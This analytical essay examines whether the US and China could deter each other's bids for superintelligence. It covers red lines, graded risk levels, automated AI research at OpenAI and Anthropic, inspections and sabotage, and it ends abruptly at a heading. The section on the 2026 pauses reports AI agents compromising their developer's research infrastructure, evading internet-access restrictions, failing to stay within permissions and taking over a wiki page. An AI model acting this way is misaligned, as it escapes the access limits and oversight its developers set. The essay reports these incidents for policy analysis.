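How dangerous a gap is depends on how fast AI is advancing. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind between 2022 and 2025. If task horizons double every seven months, a six-month lead means the leader's AI can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. With a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2.8, and with 89 days it is about four. Faster progress therefore turns the same lead into a larger difference in ability. This is why a reader who defended the 2025 paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article thinks even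 a state only slightly ahead is bidding for dominance if it attempts a recursion.

A limit on how far one country's AI can lead another's would not address loss of control. Two countries could reach superintelligence within a week of each other, with neither ever far ahead, and both lose control of it.

It also does worst on the extra condition. A country increases its lead by making better chips, hiring better researchers and selling more AI, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to do. It could even cross the line without making progress itself, if its rival had a bad year. American export controls on chips would count as a step towards the line, since they slow China down. The lead could also widen by a few weeks with each new model, without any single release being large enough to object to. The other candidate lines at least refer to something a government could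 order its companies to stop doing.

### Liu Chong's graded levels

A Chinese proposal would not set a fixed line. Liu Chong directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Choi, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean account of the South China Morning Post's reporting on 30 September 2026, Liu thinks AI is changing too fast to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. Liu wants the two countries to adjust their responses as the level of risk changes.

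The two countries would begin by agreeing on a vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers could all use. Liu asks, for example, at what level an AI's independent behaviour becomes dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow down or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. Liu wants this minimal cooperation to survive even if the technological competition gets worse.

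The proposal handles small steps better than a red line does. A parent whose only punishment is severe will hesitate to use it on a child with wet feet, and would have less trouble with a mild response to wet feet and a stronger one to wading. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of sabotage is also graded, but it consists of actions a state takes against its rival. A developer can slow or stop its own training, and a government could order it to do so without attacking anyone.

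Liu's four-level scale still needs three thresholds, but each one matters less. A project that moved up a level too early might face a few more months of testing, whereas a mistake about a single red line could start a conflict. But the top level, where training stops, would still need a definition, and a state that badly wanted to continue would dispute it as it would any other red line. Choi's account also leaves open who would decide that a project had moved up.

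Li, who heads the same think tank's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more willing to talk of limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests a multilateral framework that would "cap" the intensity of competition or draw a red line. Li also says that healthy competition means innovating at home rather than cutting off the other side's supply chain. On that view, American chip controls already fall outside healthy competition, even though they don't depend on how close anyone is to superintelligence.

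The two governments may get some practice at drawing such a line by first agreeing on a simpler one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he expects they will have to agree on how serious an AI incident must be before one notifies the other. An AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Such a threshold is easier to define than a superintelligence bid because the incident has already happened and has usually harmed someone.

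Grading a project's risk before anything has gone wrong is harder. In *超越二元论* (2025), the Peking University political scientist Qi Haotian sorts AI relations between countries by how large the risk is and how easy it is to identify. Military deployment usually carries high risk and commercial use lower risk, while risks that come from complex interactions or emerge slowly are hard to identify. A superintelligence bid that grew out of a commercial coding model would begin in the low-risk category and could become the most dangerous project of all. Qi also warns that countries that perceive a risk differently will differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take. If Chan is right that Americans think the take-off is near and the Chinese think it is remote, the two governments could assign different risk levels to the same half-automated laboratory.

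## Whether the leading AI companies are already making such a bid

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence were already under way, and that many of the world's most powerful corporations were paying for them. Later in the paper, they argue that China would not sit idle if the US government ran such a project, but they don't explain why China had sat idle while companies ran theirs.

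They may have thought that the companies wanted superintelligence but had not yet begun an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people. It is now harder to say with confidence that no recursion has begun, because OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how much of their research AI does and report large increases during 2026.

### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI has the most explicit timetable. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher", able to handle whole projects by itself, by 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern target on time. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research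 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI was judging its own work, and it used AI to classify which tasks its agents had completed successfully. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked, but this figure counts running time, so it would include any time agents spent without making progress. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

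It isn't clear how much people would do once the automated researcher existed. OpenAI writes that the system would work under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. Both could be true if people supervised research they no longer directed. OpenAI also says that it doesn't know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that rapid RSI isn't necessarily something it should pursue. Yet it calls progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission. A rival government would have to decide how much weight to give those reservations.

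Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The article reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

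Anthropic worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on what counts as close direction, so a slightly different reading of the same messages could change the 26% considerably. The absence of any AL5 work matters more for deterrence. At AL5, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic would have started an intelligence recursion if AI did this for every part of building a new model, but not if AI did it only for repairing servers.

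Other companies have published less. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang leads, released its first frontier model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and R&D World reported that it came fourth on a composite index of AI ability. The laboratory's name implies a more ambitious goal than OpenAI's timetable does, but at the time Meta looked further than OpenAI from reaching it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though he was not reporting a measurement. In China, Alibaba and Zhipu have announced aims at least as bold.

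CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. These companies have reason to exaggerate their progress to raise money, and to play it down to avoid alarming regulators. It is therefore useful that outsiders have now examined one of them closely.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in its AI at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that automation caused the speedup rather than, for example, faster growth in compute.

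In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. This was some of the best evidence at the time that recursion was not close, although outsiders had not always accepted the company's earlier judgements. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion about automated research inadequately supported, partly because the report relied on a small survey of employees.

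METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without AI's help.

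The estimate has several weaknesses. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions, writing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

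METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic changed its position, telling prospective investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. But nobody can now cite Anthropic's August finding as evidence that AI isn't greatly speeding up the company's research.

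This is still far from the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, in which AI does the work by itself and speeds it up ten times or more. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. In an independent trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't show much in general, and Anthropic has since trained better models, but the trial suggests that being able to run experiments isn't enough to produce research that experts accept.

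The remaining distance could shrink quickly. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are bad at estimating this, but suppose they were right about the parts of their work that AI speeds up. If those parts used to take a share *s* of the total time and everything else goes at its old speed, research as a whole goes

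1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12)

times as fast. This comes to 2 when *s* is about 0.55, so nearly half of the old process would still be waiting for AI to speed it up. If the same help reached 90% of the process, research would go nearly six times as fast, with people still doing the last tenth. Shortages of compute or of people to check the work might prevent this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a constraint at Anthropic by June. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

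Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She is warning about what could happen given these figures, but a single year of data from one company can't support a firm forecast. The data do support the narrower conclusion that at least one leading company is getting much closer to the kind of superintelligence bid Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter, and has told its investors so.

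### Whether a company's project is a state's bid

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat against "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a state. Private investors own most of these companies, and no government decides what they research. A secret national weapons project would also be unlikely to disclose its progress in a share prospectus. The companies disagree publicly with the US government, too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

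The closest thing to a joint programme is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Because it concerns how companies supervise themselves, it is poor evidence that Washington is directing a bid for superintelligence.

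Beijing would have as much reason to fear a superintelligence built by OpenAI as Washington would to fear one built by Alibaba, because either government could take control of a system built in its own country. The US government is already a customer of its leading AI companies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those sums are small compared with the companies' commercial revenue, and buying a model for office work or intelligence analysis doesn't make the buyer a sponsor of superintelligence. But the contracts give the armed forces experience with the models and a working relationship with their developers.

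Beijing might read too much into all this. The September agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". A Chinese analyst who had read Hendrycks and colleagues could easily take the term in their sense rather than Washington's looser one. Chinese officials who are used to having great influence over their own companies may also assume that Washington could stop OpenAI, and so treat its failure to do so as approval. A more careful analyst would notice the public arguments between Trump and Amodei, which are evidence against a secret joint project.

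The distinction between company and state also affects whether a threat would work. If China threatened to sabotage a recursion at Anthropic, the company might slow down on its own, or it might ask Washington for protection. The government would then have to choose between restraining an American company and risking a conflict over a project it had never decided to start. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, so he might well choose to protect Anthropic, and it would then be hard to call the project merely a company's.

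It therefore makes sense to treat a company's goal as a state's bid once the state knows what the company is doing and shields it from interference. That hasn't clearly happened in either country. But a government can end up defending a bid it didn't plan, and Anthropic's public filings now give the US government notice of how fast the research is moving.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies have voluntarily stopped work, which would not be expected of companies determined to reach superintelligence first. After discovering on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. In September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access,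 OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) then reported that the company had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei announced this on 30 November and said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to his proposals, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to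 require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Pressure has also come from employees, who called for limits in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

The companies lost valuable time by taking these steps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But they postponed work without giving up the goal. OpenAI confirmed its March 2028 target on the same page that described its summer pause. Its figures also show that much research can continue during a restriction. In the week after 7 August, when OpenAI tightened security around Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which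 offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

The pauses also aren't evidence that foreign threats were deterring anyone. OpenAI stopped because its own agents misbehaved, and Anthropic said no incident had caused its delay. Anthropic did delay partly to protect its weights from theft, but a company that worries about theft has a reason to improve its security and then carry on. Anthropic's safety policy calls for better protection against theft once AI has doubled the speed of its research. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave projects exposed, while Anthropic plans to do nearly the opposite, as is natural for a company with valuable secrets.

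In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading AI companies in several countries to slow down or pause together and check that the others had done so. It argued that a company that paused alone would mostly change who was ahead. This argument for an agreement between rivals applies to the United States and China at least as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why no sabotage is publicly known

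One theory holds that superpowers already live under mutual assured AI malfunction. If so, and if the Manhattan Projects were under way in 2025 and at least one has since doubled its speed, rivals should have responded by now. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged any of the projects.

The simplest explanation is that foreign leaders don't believe superintelligence is close. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on it, and that one should assume Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Analysts may understand them, but someone still has to persuade a leader to attack a nuclear power's most valuable companies. Even specialists were slow to see the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial,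 and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The three models that made it visible were unreleased, and experts in Berkeley learned of it only after 11 weeks inside the company, so a foreign government could easily have missed it.

Inability to break in is a less convincing explanation, because the companies' security is so lax. Even OpenAI's own agents compromised its research systems. Doing lasting damage may be much harder than breaking in. OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra to other models within a week, and it could presumably do the same after a hacker ruined a training run. A state might reasonably decide that delaying its rival by a few weeks was not worth the trouble an attack would cause.

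China may also have more to gain by stealing from American companies than by sabotaging them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI would be about twice as far behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. Sabotage would interrupt that learning and might expose the spies and stolen passwords that any theft relied on. China could still have this motive after a recursion starts, because an automated researcher would be extremely valuable to steal. The thief could run copies of it on its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage on the lowest rung of their escalation ladder, as preparation for sabotage, but a state that is good at espionage may see no reason to escalate further.

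Sabotage may also have happened without anyone revealing it. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for about a year before a security company identified it in 2010. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a company might mistake sabotage for a bug, and a company that discovered an attack might not want its customers to know. According to Fortune, OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. There is no good way to rule out secret sabotage, but METR's findings limit how much it can have achieved, because Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace even if someone has been sabotaging it.

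The explanation for the absence of sabotage most favourable to Hendrycks and colleagues is that nobody has crossed their line, which is a huge fleet of AIs doing AI research with full autonomy. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, so it may already have the fleet, but people were supervising the research. On this account, rivals are waiting for fully autonomous research to begin.

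But a rival waiting for a line to be crossed has good reason to tell others where it is, because even if sabotage can be secret, a threat deters only people who have heard it. Neither China nor the United States is publicly known to have warned that it would act against a recursion at one of the other's companies. Governments could have warned each other privately, but the companies that decide how much research to automate would also need to hear the threat, and they are publishing their timetables as though they expected nothing worse than regulation. Disbelief and a preference for stealing the technology explain the silence better than a line that nobody has crossed. These explanations also give less reason to expect that either government would act if an American or Chinese company handed the rest of its research over to AI.

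## Whether rivals could see a bid and stop it

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed that fully autonomous AI research counted as a superintelligence bid, each government would still have to find out whether a company in the other country was doing it. It would then need a way to stop the research that was worth the risk.

### What an outsider can see

Satellites can photograph a large datacentre while it is still under construction, along with its cooling equipment and grid connection. The power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips the site can run. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can power about 50,000 chips. Trade records and chipmakers' accounts help show how many chips a country has bought, though smuggling makes the count less reliable.

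None of this shows what the chips are computing. A datacentre looks the same from orbit after its owner finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient. A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR had to spend 11 weeks inside Anthropic to measure how much unreleased models had sped up the company's research.

Automated research is especially hard to spot because the AI agents doing it use the same chips, and about as much power, as agents writing software for customers. A company that moved much of its compute into research would have less to sell, so its customers might notice higher prices or tighter limits on use. But a chip shortage or a big training run would have the same effect, and a rival would probably need a source inside the company to tell the difference.

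Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, assume that other governments will be able to see breakthroughs towards AGI fairly easily, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their progress. OpenAI's published timetable and Anthropic's disclosures to investors support this assumption so far. But these disclosures are mostly voluntary, and a company that expected sabotage would have good reason to stop making them. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that a visible commercial industry could serve as cover for military work.

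### Missed bids and false alarms

The AI Frontiers essay on observability, published in August 2025, gives two examples of how states could misjudge whether a rival is bidding for superintelligence. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud-computing service. American officials mistake this for a superintelligence bid and order sabotage, and China retaliates. In the second, American spies miss a powerful new model design, so the United States does nothing and China gets superintelligence first. The essay argues that either mistake could threaten a country's existence.

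It gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The first is that chips, compute and datacentres are imperfect measures of progress, since better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an advance, though R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the frontier and did not give China a lead over the United States.

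A breakthrough that took only days would also leave no time to confirm it. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years is more likely and would probably give China time to notice. A defender of the 2025 paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, also expects a recursion to take months and be noticeable. But Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders could have excellent intelligence about an American project and still underestimate its consequences.

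The essay's third reason is that there are many places to watch. According to the essay, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. American spies have fewer Chinese companies to follow, and many of those companies publish their models, but their close ties to the state make them harder to infiltrate.

Finally, spying can make matters worse. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it, and the rival can't easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the project or to steal from it. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced.

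The costs of the two mistakes are very unequal, which affects how sure a state would need to be before it acted. Let *q* be the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid, *L* the loss if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that sabotage works and *W* the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile when

*q* > *W* / (*sL*).

If *L* is 40 times *W* and sabotage works half the time, the state should sabotage a project once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the project is a bid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of the bids and 10% of the ordinary projects. They will flag 116 projects, of which 18 are bids and 98 are ordinary. About 16% of the flagged projects are bids, which is well above 5%, so the state would sabotage all 116.

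These figures are only illustrative, and a state would surely become more cautious after its first few attacks. But they show how a government could reason carefully and still do most of its damage to the economic competition it had agreed to leave alone. Better information would help a great deal. If agencies wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary projects, about 65% of the flagged projects would be real bids.

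### Declared datacentres, inspections and verifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues saw part of this problem, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. They want states to develop ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a datacentre that only runs consumer services.

As a simple first step, each country could declare its large datacentres and the number of chips in each. Its rival could compare the list with satellite photographs and chip sales. Leaving a large site off the list would be suspicious whatever the site was for, which would give states something observable to act on. Declarations wouldn't help if a company did the forbidden research in a declared datacentre. Inspectors could visit and count the chips, but they would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

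Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier could eventually check a datacentre without revealing its secrets. The two governments would agree on a question, such as whether AI agents at the site were doing research without human direction. They would examine the verifier together and seal it inside the datacentre, where it would read the code and the records of what the chips had run. It would send out only a yes or a no. One answer a day adds up to at most 365 bits a year, far too little to copy a model.

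The host would still have to trust that the verifier could not secretly send out more information, and the rival would have to trust that the host had supplied complete and genuine records. The question would also be hard to answer. Anthropic has full access to its own records, yet its estimate of how much research Claude leads depends heavily on what counts as close human direction. A sealed verifier would face the same difficulty, and no outsider could examine the evidence to settle a dispute.

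In August 2025 AI Frontiers objected that such verifiers didn't yet exist and might not until after AI had passed the critical thresholds. Delaney likewise treats verification as still needing research funding. The most informative outside examination since then is METR's in 2026. It worked rather like a human version of the verifier, in that METR saw confidential evidence and published its conclusions with much of that evidence redacted.

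So an outsider can learn a lot about automated research without making everything public. But Anthropic chose to cooperate, and METR is an American organisation that Beijing has no particular reason to trust. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% during an 11-week inspection. No Chinese inspector is publicly known to have had comparable access to an American AI company, or an American inspector to a Chinese one.

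### What an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the trade-off in 2020. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can watch its rival closely enough to be sure the rival is doing the same. But monitoring that close may reveal enough to make the monitored state easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if monitoring can prove compliance without exceeding what the monitored state can safely accept.

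Vaynman and Volpe explain, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, that international inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about the country's conventional forces. But they think inspectors checking a general-purpose AI model would probably need to know its algorithms, its training data and how its owners were using it. They conclude that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency wouldn't work.

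The argument is strongest for a datacentre that serves both companies and the armed forces. Such a datacentre might run AI for a bank, a delivery company and an army's supply service. Inspectors looking for forbidden research would have to check all three customers' work, because the datacentre's owner could hide the research under any of their names. The inspectors might then learn how the army planned to supply its troops in a war. But if the government exempted the army's share from inspection, a superintelligence bid could be hidden there.

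Keeping military AI in separate buildings wouldn't entirely solve this, because military and commercial systems may use the same models. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put a version of Claude on a Top Secret network for American nuclear-security officials to test. If armed forces rely on a commercial model, a Chinese inspector who studied it closely enough to certify it might also learn about weaknesses in the military version.

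Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinctive hardware. They point out that governments have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so observers could easily tell them apart.

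This would make it safer to admit inspectors to commercial datacentres, but it draws the line in the wrong place for detecting a superintelligence bid. The companies closest to automating AI research are commercial, so their research would fall on the civilian side of the cartel's line. To make a bid visible, companies would have to move automated research onto separate hardware and declare it. Sealed verifiers address the trade-off more directly, since they are meant to prove more while revealing less. If they worked, they could make an agreement possible where ordinary inspections couldn't.

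### Whether sabotage would delay a project long enough

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. That is about as long as the American lead over China by most recent estimates, so such a delay could let China catch up or give the two governments time to negotiate. A delay of a few weeks would do neither, unless the attacker could keep repeating it. If each attack delayed the project by six weeks and the attacker needed 26 weeks to prepare the next one, the project would lose a little under a quarter of its time, which would slow a bid without stopping it.

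Delaney thinks a determined China could delay American AI considerably without using nuclear weapons, because so much of the compute is in a few places. China might also benefit just from claiming to have corrupted an American model, since the Pentagon would hesitate to trust it with military work. But Delaney also thinks the United States might continue AI development in hardened underground datacentres, or spread its training over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild datacentres or train their models elsewhere.

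Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues more generally that an attack small enough to conceal will probably do limited damage, while one big enough to cripple the American AI industry would be obvious. A government might therefore see little value in the safer, concealed attack and consider the more effective one far too dangerous.

A quiet attack may still be tempting because, as Mueller notes, poor odds of success don't deter an attacker that has almost nothing to lose by trying. A superintelligence bid might therefore attract a lot of sabotage that fails to stop it. Mazarr adds that a state that built superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to prevent the attack. So sabotage would have to come early, when the evidence of a bid is weakest.

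### Whether it would bring retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state might not carry out the sabotage it had threatened, because a cyberattack could provoke a nuclear response. China might prefer some chance of American domination later to a risk of nuclear war now. Missiles would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, the United States probably could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

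Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an ongoing conflict, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. The bombing is therefore weak evidence about whether China would attack a datacentre in a nuclear-armed country in peacetime.

A secret attack avoids retaliation only while it stays secret. The attacker would have to weigh the chance of discovery, and the victim might blame the wrong country. Mueller therefore thinks it is clearly worthwhile for states to get better at identifying attackers. This would make retaliation more credible and sabotage therefore riskier, which would help protect the permitted competition from false alarms but would also protect a superintelligence bid.

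Delaney still thinks the United States would probably back down if China acted, because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could present the retreat as a response to safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than admitting China had forced it. But China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, and Washington might think a new threat was also a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, fortify its AI industry and hide its progress. That would make China's threats less credible and bids harder to see.

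### Whether it could spare the permitted competition

How precisely a state can sabotage a bid depends on what the bid consists of. A very large training run is a single project, so an attacker could in principle spoil it without disturbing the company's customers. Fully autonomous research is much harder to single out, because the agents may run on the same model and in the same buildings as the company's commercial services. Shutting down those buildings would stop the bid, but it would also cut off every business that relied on them. Delaney warns that China might intend a limited attack on AI, but Washington might see it as an attack on American economic and military power.

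If companies kept automated research on separate, declared hardware, rivals could see it and attack it without damaging much else. A company would have little reason to agree, since it would be paying to make its most valuable project an easier target. A government that wanted to protect the rest of its economy might require the separation, but only if it already accepted that rivals were entitled to stop a bid.

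Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI industry makes it less important to identify a bid correctly, but does nothing to stop one. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace.

### Which state is more likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) study whether the race for AGI might lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be worse off if it waits. They develop a framework of the pressures towards such a war and apply it to three scenarios. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised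 version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

Import AI reports that, in their framework, leaders mainly consider how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. A state that is behind has worse odds of success and more to lose, because it has to attack a stronger country over something that country may build later. A state that already has AGI would know much more about what it was protecting and might have better weapons.

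The low probability of war is reassuring, but it makes a threat of open attack harder to believe. Quieter sabotage is still possible. Delaney's estimates imply about a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China both expects to be disempowered and delays American AI by at least six months. This is compatible with the RAND finding, since much of the sabotage he has in mind would fall short of war.

The finding about monopolies is a bigger problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose plan relies on states that are behind to stop whoever is ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader is more likely to attack, and would do so to keep its rivals from catching up. Sabotage would then help create the strategic monopoly that the plan is meant to prevent.

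Whether a rival would attack to stop a bid depends largely on what its leaders believe about AGI. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a great-power war difficult, and that preventive conflict over AGI is unlikely if policymakers agree. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws on the RAND study to describe the opposite case. Preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

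Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warns that people who advise governments may make war more likely by explaining how powerful AI could become. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. The problem is harder for supporters of deterrence, because their threat is credible only if leaders believe a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, and leaders who believe that will also be quicker to attack on weak evidence.

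## Whether falling behind would push a state to gamble on superintelligence

A state that fears its rival is pulling ahead, and doubts it could stop it by sabotage, can also make its own bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that losing ground in chips, weapons and commerce would be bearable. But a government that expects to keep losing ground has less to protect, so it may take a risk that a government in a stronger position would refuse.

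Political scientists have studied the same temptation in decisions about war. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), treated it as a motive for preventive war. Dale Copeland applied similar reasoning to trade in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Some theorists hold that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while others hold that dependence on foreigners makes states insecure and aggressive. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A state that depends on imports and expects to keep getting them has a strong reason for peace. If it expects its rivals to cut them off, it also expects to decline, and using force becomes more attractive.

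Copeland's theory is about expectations of future trade, so a state could become more dangerous while its imports were still arriving if it expected to lose them. Chinese AI companies depend on foreign chips, and the Chinese government has to guess whether those companies will still be able to get them in five years.

### A worked example

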